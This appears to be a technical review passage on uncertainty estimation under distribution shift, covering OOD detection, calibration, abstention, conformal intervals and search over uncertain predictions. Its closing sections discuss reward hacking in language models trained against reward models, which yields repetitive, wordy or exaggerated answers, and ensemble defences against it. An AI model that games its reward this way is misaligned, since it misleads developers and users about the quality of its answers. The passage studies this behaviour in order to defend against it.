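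Detectors based on diffusion models can also mistake unfamiliar images for familiar ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and many detectors assume that it will reconstruct familiar images better than unfamiliar ones. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) separates the difference in average error between the two groups into two parts. The first is how much harder the unfamiliar images are to denoise, even for an ideal model trained on them. The second is the penalty for using a model trained on the wrong images, which is never negative. Suppose the ideal models would leave an error of 5 on familiar images and 2 on unfamiliar ones, because the unfamiliar ones are plainer, and the penalty is 1. The unfamiliar images then have an error of 3, which is below 5, so a detector would rate them as more familiar.

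Li and colleagues saw such a failure in a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The model often accurately reconstructed pictures of textures it had never trained on, and its loss detected these pictures very poorly, though it detected photographs of plants and animals reasonably well. Javid and colleagues therefore combine the reconstruction error with the sensitivity of the model's internal features to small changes in the input. This raised the average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the best earlier methods.

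Järve and colleagues modelled the density of a classifier's features. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, this gave an AUROC of 0.869, almost the same as the single network's 0.872 in the 2026 benchmark. With the two datasets swapped, the density method's AUROC was 0.731.

### Larger models and different goals

Larger pretrained models reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. In the comparison of 14 models, with the highest logit as the score, a standard ResNet-50 classified 80% of ImageNet-OOD images as familiar. ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large model pretrained on internet images, classified 45% as familiar. Li and colleagues suggest that diverse training data leads a model to learn more features, including some that separate new classes from old ones. For some models, part of the improvement arose because their pretraining data included the source of ImageNet-OOD's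 images, so the "unfamiliar" classes were not entirely new to them.

Järve and colleagues also cite a theorem that no method can learn to detect every kind of OOD input from familiar data alone. The objection that a detector lacks information about the OOD distribution therefore applies to every such method, not only to those based on uncertainty. A score can still be useful if the shifts that occur tend to raise it.

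A user may also care more about whether a prediction is wrong than about where the input came from. Flagging a scan from a new hospital wastes a doctor's time if the network diagnosed it correctly. An ambiguous scan from the old hospital, however, may well deserve a second look. Li and colleagues themselves say that, under mild covariate shift, users often want a model that stays accurate despite the shift rather than one that detects it. This resembles the conflict between good generalization and high uncertainty away from the training data.

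How well an uncertainty method detects OOD images can be a poor guide to how well it identifies avoidable error on familiar ones. Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 methods on both tasks. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for near OOD images and 0.04 for far ones. The correlations were higher for estimating people's ages from photographs, at 0.64 and 0.47.

OOD detection is still a standard test of epistemic uncertainty. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses it while acknowledging the objection by Li and colleagues.

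### How many alarms would be right?

AUROC and FPR@95 don't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Hofman and colleagues' 2026 benchmark used equal numbers of familiar and OOD images, but in practice unfamiliar inputs may be rare. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, 1% of them from a different distribution, and its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Its FPR@95 is 60%, slightly better than the averages Li and colleagues measured.

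| | Shifted | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 495 | 535 |
| Accepted | 60 | 9,405 | 9,465 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 535 flags are correct, or about 7%, and the detector misses 60 shifted inputs. If there were equal numbers of familiar and shifted inputs, 89% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

Even if the system caught all 100 shifted inputs, the 495 false alarms would remain, so only 17% of the flags would be correct. A stricter threshold that accepts 99% of familiar inputs would reduce the false alarms to 99. But if the scores of familiar and shifted inputs follow Gaussians with equal spread, it would catch only about 18 of the shifted inputs instead of 40.

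Checking the 495 false alarms is wasted effort for a user looking only for shifted inputs. Some are still worth checking if the user wants to find likely mistakes, because the model can also be wrong about familiar inputs that are ambiguous.

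## What can uncertainty estimates do for a system used under distribution shift?

Detecting an unfamiliar input is useful only if it changes what the system or its developers do. The system could abstain, hand the case to a person or fall back on a safe action. Its developers could also use uncertainty to decide which data to collect, or to lower the scores of options whose predicted value is based on little data. These uses require the estimate to have different properties.

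| Use | What the estimate has to get right |
|---|---|
| Abstaining on a fixed share of inputs | The order: wrong predictions should be more uncertain than right ones |
| Handing cases to a person | The order, plus a threshold that flags no more cases than people can check |
| Falling back on a safe action | The size: the probability of an error has to be correct on the shifted inputs |
| Choosing data to collect | The order of epistemic uncertainty alone, since more data cannot remove noise |
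| Penalizing uncertain options | The size, especially for options whose value the model overestimates |

Handing a case to a person helps only if the person does better on it than the network would. Suppose a network flags 200 of 1,000 scans as uncertain and would diagnose half of those 200 correctly. A doctor who gets 70% of them right adds 40 correct diagnoses. If the scans are so blurred that the doctor also gets only half right, handing them over gains nothing. A shift can also make the network flag 900 scans when the doctor has time for only 200.

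A system needs accurate probabilities to decide when to stop and fall back to a safe action. Suppose it earns 1 point if it continues correctly, loses 99 if it continues wrongly and gets 0 if it stops. It should continue only if the chance of being right is above 99%. If it estimates 99.5% but the true figure under shift is 95%, it will continue and lose 4 points on average. Correctly ranking the inputs by how likely it is to be right would not prevent this, because the system must compare continuing with stopping on each input.

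A score for choosing training data that counts noise in the data as uncertainty can keep selecting examples from which the network learns nothing. A purely epistemic score, which leaves that noise out, can also fail, as the mean-field network's did on the naval dataset. Reward models predict how people would rate a language model's answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Gleave and Irving that choosing these models' training examples by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random.

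### Calibration as the shift grows

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared uncertainty methods on increasingly corrupted data. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five levels of intensity. Accuracy and calibration got worse with more distortion for every method. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images but fell behind dropout and ensembles as the distortion grew. On a dataset of online advertisements, where they replaced some of the categories at random, temperature scaling gave worse probabilities than no correction.

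Ensembles of ten networks did best on most tasks, and five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters was no better than the ordinary one under medium or heavy distortion, although it was still much smaller than ten networks. The exception was handwritten digits, where variational inference had the lowest accuracy on clean images but the best probabilities under heavy shift.

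More recent work confirms that good calibration on familiar data is a poor predictor of calibration under shift. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, most of them large pretrained networks. They froze each encoder and trained a small classifier on its features, using four datasets of satellite and aerial images. They then added simulated clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. The encoders' calibration ranking on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under moderate cloud (rank correlation 0.07).

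The usual remedies did not help much. For encoders pretrained on satellite images, the calibration error under moderate cloud was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles gave a partial improvement, but their five members shared one fixed encoder and differed only in the final layer, so they could not capture uncertainty about the features. The result therefore does not contradict the better performance of ensembles of whole networks in 2019. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

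### How much can abstention help?

A network that is right 80% of the time could in principle answer 80% of its inputs without error, by rejecting exactly the ones it gets wrong. If it has to answer 90%, its accuracy on those inputs can be at most 0.8/0.9, or about 89%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the difference between this ideal and the actual accuracy the selective classification gap. They trace it to unpredictable labels, limits of the network, mistakes in ranking the inputs by confidence, small test sets, and practical problems such as distribution shift.

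Recalibration does little to improve how confidence scores rank inputs. If it lowers two scores from 0.99 and 0.98 to 0.7 and 0.6, the network still answers the same input first. Temperature scaling can reorder inputs slightly when there are more than two classes, but it left the gap almost unchanged in Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100. Ensembles reduced the gap most, because averaging several networks can change which inputs receive low confidence. Rabanser and Papernot also found that the gap widened when they distorted CIFAR-10 images more heavily and when they tested a cancer detector on data from a different hospital.

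Lehmann and colleagues measured how much accuracy improved when a classifier rejected the 10% of images it was least confident about. The improvement fell to zero as image corruption increased, and for the most overconfident encoders, rejecting these images slightly reduced accuracy. They conclude that abstaining on low-confidence images cannot prevent mistakes made with high confidence.

Part of this decline follows arithmetically from low accuracy. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy was 15%, so even a perfect ranking could raise it only to 17% by rejecting a tenth of the images. Lehmann and colleagues also report a fairer measure, which averages the selective classification gap over every possible share of rejected images. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random rejection scores −a ln a, where a is the accuracy. The last column uses this formula.

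| Test images | Accuracy | Average gap | Average gap if rejecting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Moderate cloud | 0.34 | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Heaviest cloud | 0.15 | 0.201 | 0.28 |

By this measure, confidence provided roughly three quarters of the possible benefit on clean images, half under moderate cloud and less than a third under the heaviest cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, it still ranked images better than chance, but the system would have had to reject at least 85% of them to avoid errors. When so many images must be rejected, an alarm about the whole image source would be more useful than a ranking of individual images.

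### Intervals beyond the training range

In regression, a system can abstain when its prediction interval is too wide to act on. This works only if the intervals widen enough under shift. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested whether they do, using 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. They tuned every method on in-distribution data only, as an engineer would have to.

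Under mild shift, the new cases overlapped with the training data but included, for example, more of the hottest days. Under severe shift, the new cases in five datasets fell entirely beyond the training range, such as concrete older than any used in training. In the other two datasets, the new cases came from an engine fault absent from the training data and from an air-quality sensor's first winter.

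Several of the methods use conformal prediction, which widens a model's intervals until they contain the desired share of answers on held-out data. Its guarantee holds only if the new data comes from the same source as the held-out data. The table shows what share of answers fell inside intervals meant to contain 95% of them, and how wide those intervals were compared with the full range of answers.

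| Method | Familiar data | Mild shift | Severe shift | Width under severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 |

The ensemble's intervals were far too narrow under severe shift, but they tended to be wider where the errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. They could therefore help users choose which predictions to check, but not decide whether a prediction is safe to act on.

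The Gaussian processes' intervals contained more of the answers mainly because they were so wide. With one kernel, the intervals on the naval dataset contained every answer but were twice as wide as the full range of answers, so they were useless. Choosing the kernel on familiar data did not solve this. Doing so for the conformal version raised the share of answers its intervals contained from 25% to 72% on the building-heating dataset but lowered it from 100% to 54% on the naval dataset.

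One conformal method gives more weight to held-out examples that resemble the new input and declines to give an interval when too few do. On the five datasets that moved beyond the training range, it abstained on an average of 98% of cases. Lawal and colleagues consider this the appropriate response, since the familiar data contains no information about errors beyond that range. The engineer then needs another plan, such as waiting for the concrete to age and testing it.

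The method's answers were not always reliable. It answered only about eight concrete-strength cases per run, and its intervals contained the true strength in 67% of them. It also cannot detect a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct answer when the inputs still look familiar. It sometimes abstains only because it has too little calibration data. On a small yacht dataset, it declined 31% of familiar cases.

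### When a better posterior predicts worse

A method designed to represent uncertainty well can predict less accurately under shift than a single trained network. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) tested Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a near-exact method used as a reference for Bayesian inference. On clean CIFAR-10 images, averaging over HMC samples was more than five percentage points more accurate than a single trained network. On the most heavily pixelated images, the HMC average was 44% accurate, while the single network was 69% accurate.

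They use "dead pixels" to explain the problem. In MNIST, the corner pixels are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. The weights attached to them have no effect on the training predictions, so the data doesn't constrain them. Their posterior is the same as their prior, and each HMC sample gives them random values. Ordinary training with weight decay pulls these weights to zero instead. If noise then brightens a corner, the predictions of the network trained with weight decay don't change, but each HMC sample adds a random signal.

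These random signals cancel out on average in a model that is linear in its weights, but not in a ReLU network. Suppose a hidden unit receives 1 from the rest of the image, the corner pixel has a value of 3, and that pixel's weight w has mean 0 and variance 1. The unit's input is 1 + 3w, which still averages 1, but the ReLU sets negative values to zero, which raises the average output to 1.76. Many dead pixels can distort the hidden layer much more.

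The same thing happens in any direction in which the training inputs never vary, even if no single pixel is constant. In convolutional networks, it happens when small patches of the training images never vary in some direction. Deep ensembles largely avoid the problem because each member is an ordinary trained network.

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives such weights little freedom. For the first layer, it is a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

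αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. If the inputs do not vary in some direction, the weights in that direction have a variance of only ε. A second prior constrains the sum of the weights, to deal with corruptions that change the average pixel value. The first prior helped in most tests, especially with noise, and often brought HMC close to deep ensembles. HMC still did worse than a single network on images with altered contrast.

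The weight of a dead pixel plays the same role as w₂ in the earlier linear model, where random values of w₂ made the models disagree about unfamiliar inputs. Setting these weights close to zero improves predictions on noisy digits, but it also stops a bright corner from raising the network's uncertainty. This helps if the corner is irrelevant but hurts if it indicates something new.

A system that can abstain may work better with a network that makes more errors but is uncertain about them, so HMC is not always the worse choice when its accuracy is poor. However, HMC doesn't guarantee that uncertainty, and its intervals were overconfident in Sheinkman and Wade's experiments.

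### Why searching for the best option is risky

Some systems search through options, such as new materials or answers to a question, for the one that a model predicts has the highest value. This search favours good options, but also options that the model overestimates.

Suppose a model predicts the values of 1,000 options, all of which have a true value of 0. For 990 of them, training data was plentiful and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. For the other ten, data was sparse and the standard deviation is 1. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, the highest prediction averages about 0.3 among the 990 and 1.5 among the ten. A search that picks the option with the highest prediction will choose one of the ten about 99% of the time, although they are 1% of the options.

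Searching through more options makes the overestimate larger. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors have mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance v, the average overestimate of the best of K options is at most

√(2v ln K)

With v = 1, this is 2.1 for ten options and 3.7 for a thousand. It grows slowly with K, but a search that moves into sparse regions also increases v.

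A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty, such as two standard deviations, from each predicted value. Suppose an option that the training data covers well has a predicted value of 1, and one that it covers poorly has a predicted value of 2 but a true value of 0.

| Option | Predicted value | Reported standard deviation | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
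| Poorly covered, adequate estimate | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Poorly covered, estimate too small | 2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

If the reported standard deviation is 1, the penalty prevents the mistake. If it is 0.3, the system chooses the worthless option, even though the estimate correctly ranks that option as more uncertain. The system chooses the well-covered option only if the reported standard deviation is above 0.6.

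The designer could instead subtract more than five standard deviations, which would also reject the worthless option when its standard deviation is 0.3. But a large penalty can reject good options just because they are new. Even with a penalty of two standard deviations, an option that is really worth 2 scores 0 if its standard deviation is 1.

The penalty also creates a new weakness, because the search now favors options with a large overestimate and a small reported uncertainty. Ensembles whose spread stops growing far from the data are a particular risk, since the error can keep growing after the penalty levels off.

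### Reward models

Developers of language models face this problem when they use reward models. They train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then either train the language model to earn high scores from it or generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. In reward hacking, the score rises but the quality does not. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, the answers can become repetitive, wordy or exaggerated.

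Two studies from 2023 tested ensembles as a defence against reward hacking. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and compared three ways to combine the ensemble's scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty both prevented reward hacking. The average failed to prevent it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the same two methods reduced reward hacking, but preventing it completely also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model.

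Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models pretrained with different random seeds generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both did better than a single reward model, but neither eliminated reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors.

Newer theory clarifies what these methods can achieve. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from one formula for the reward to use in training:

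−β ln E[exp(−r/β)]

The average E runs over the plausible rewards r for an answer, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original language model. The formula gives the average reward when β is large and the lowest reward when β is small. In between, it is approximately the average minus the variance divided by 2β. If two reward models score an answer 1 and 3 and β is 1, the exact result is 1.57 and the approximation is 1.5. If both score it 3, the formula returns 3 for every β, even if the answer is worthless.

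As in other ensembles, an error that all the reward models share does not show up in their disagreement. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can reveal it, because an answer that every model overrates by 2 points gets the same scores as one that really is 2 points better. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that when the models share a bias, larger ensembles bring training closer to the behaviour that the biased average rates highest.

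In one experiment, Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to pick the best of 32 answers from a small language model for each of 120 mathematics problems. For 44 of the problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct. Picking the answer with the highest average score found a correct answer for 12 problems, subtracting an uncertainty penalty found one for 13, and using the best single reward model found one for 9. These differences are too small to show that any rule is better, and the test is weak because the language model rarely solves a problem.

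*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty that does not rely on disagreement between reward models. The penalty grows as an answer's features move away from those of answers produced before reinforcement learning, so it can penalize a strange answer that every reward model scores highly. But it is still subject to feature collapse, so it would miss an answer that is bad in a way the features do not capture.

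### Doubt about the training procedure

Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble shows how much the training procedure leaves undecided, but it doesn't show whether that procedure was the right one to use. The models can all agree and predict people's ratings perfectly even if the ratings are the wrong target. For example, if people prefer confident answers to correct ones, every model trained on their preferences will learn to reward confidence.

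The same gap appears when researchers look for a concept inside a network. They could estimate uncertainty about dogs by training a dozen networks, using one technique to find the direction in each network's features that represents dogs, and measuring the spread of the results. This estimate would depend on the technique, because another technique might find different directions in the same networks.

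When models predict a physical quantity such as the energy of a crystal, measurements can reveal an error that all the models share. There are no verified labels to check against for human values, and people may disagree about what a correct label would be. More data of the same kind would make the models agree more closely without showing that they had learned the right thing.

Developers could capture some of this doubt about the procedure by training models with different architectures, rating instructions or ways of asking people what they want, and then measuring how much the models disagree. The disagreement would reflect only the alternatives that someone thought to include, and the developers would have to decide how much weight to give each one.

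Another approach is to treat training as communication. Developers try to convey what they want through the data and the architecture, and the system should be uncertain about what they meant. Training an ensemble on one set of ratings already commits it to one interpretation of what they meant.
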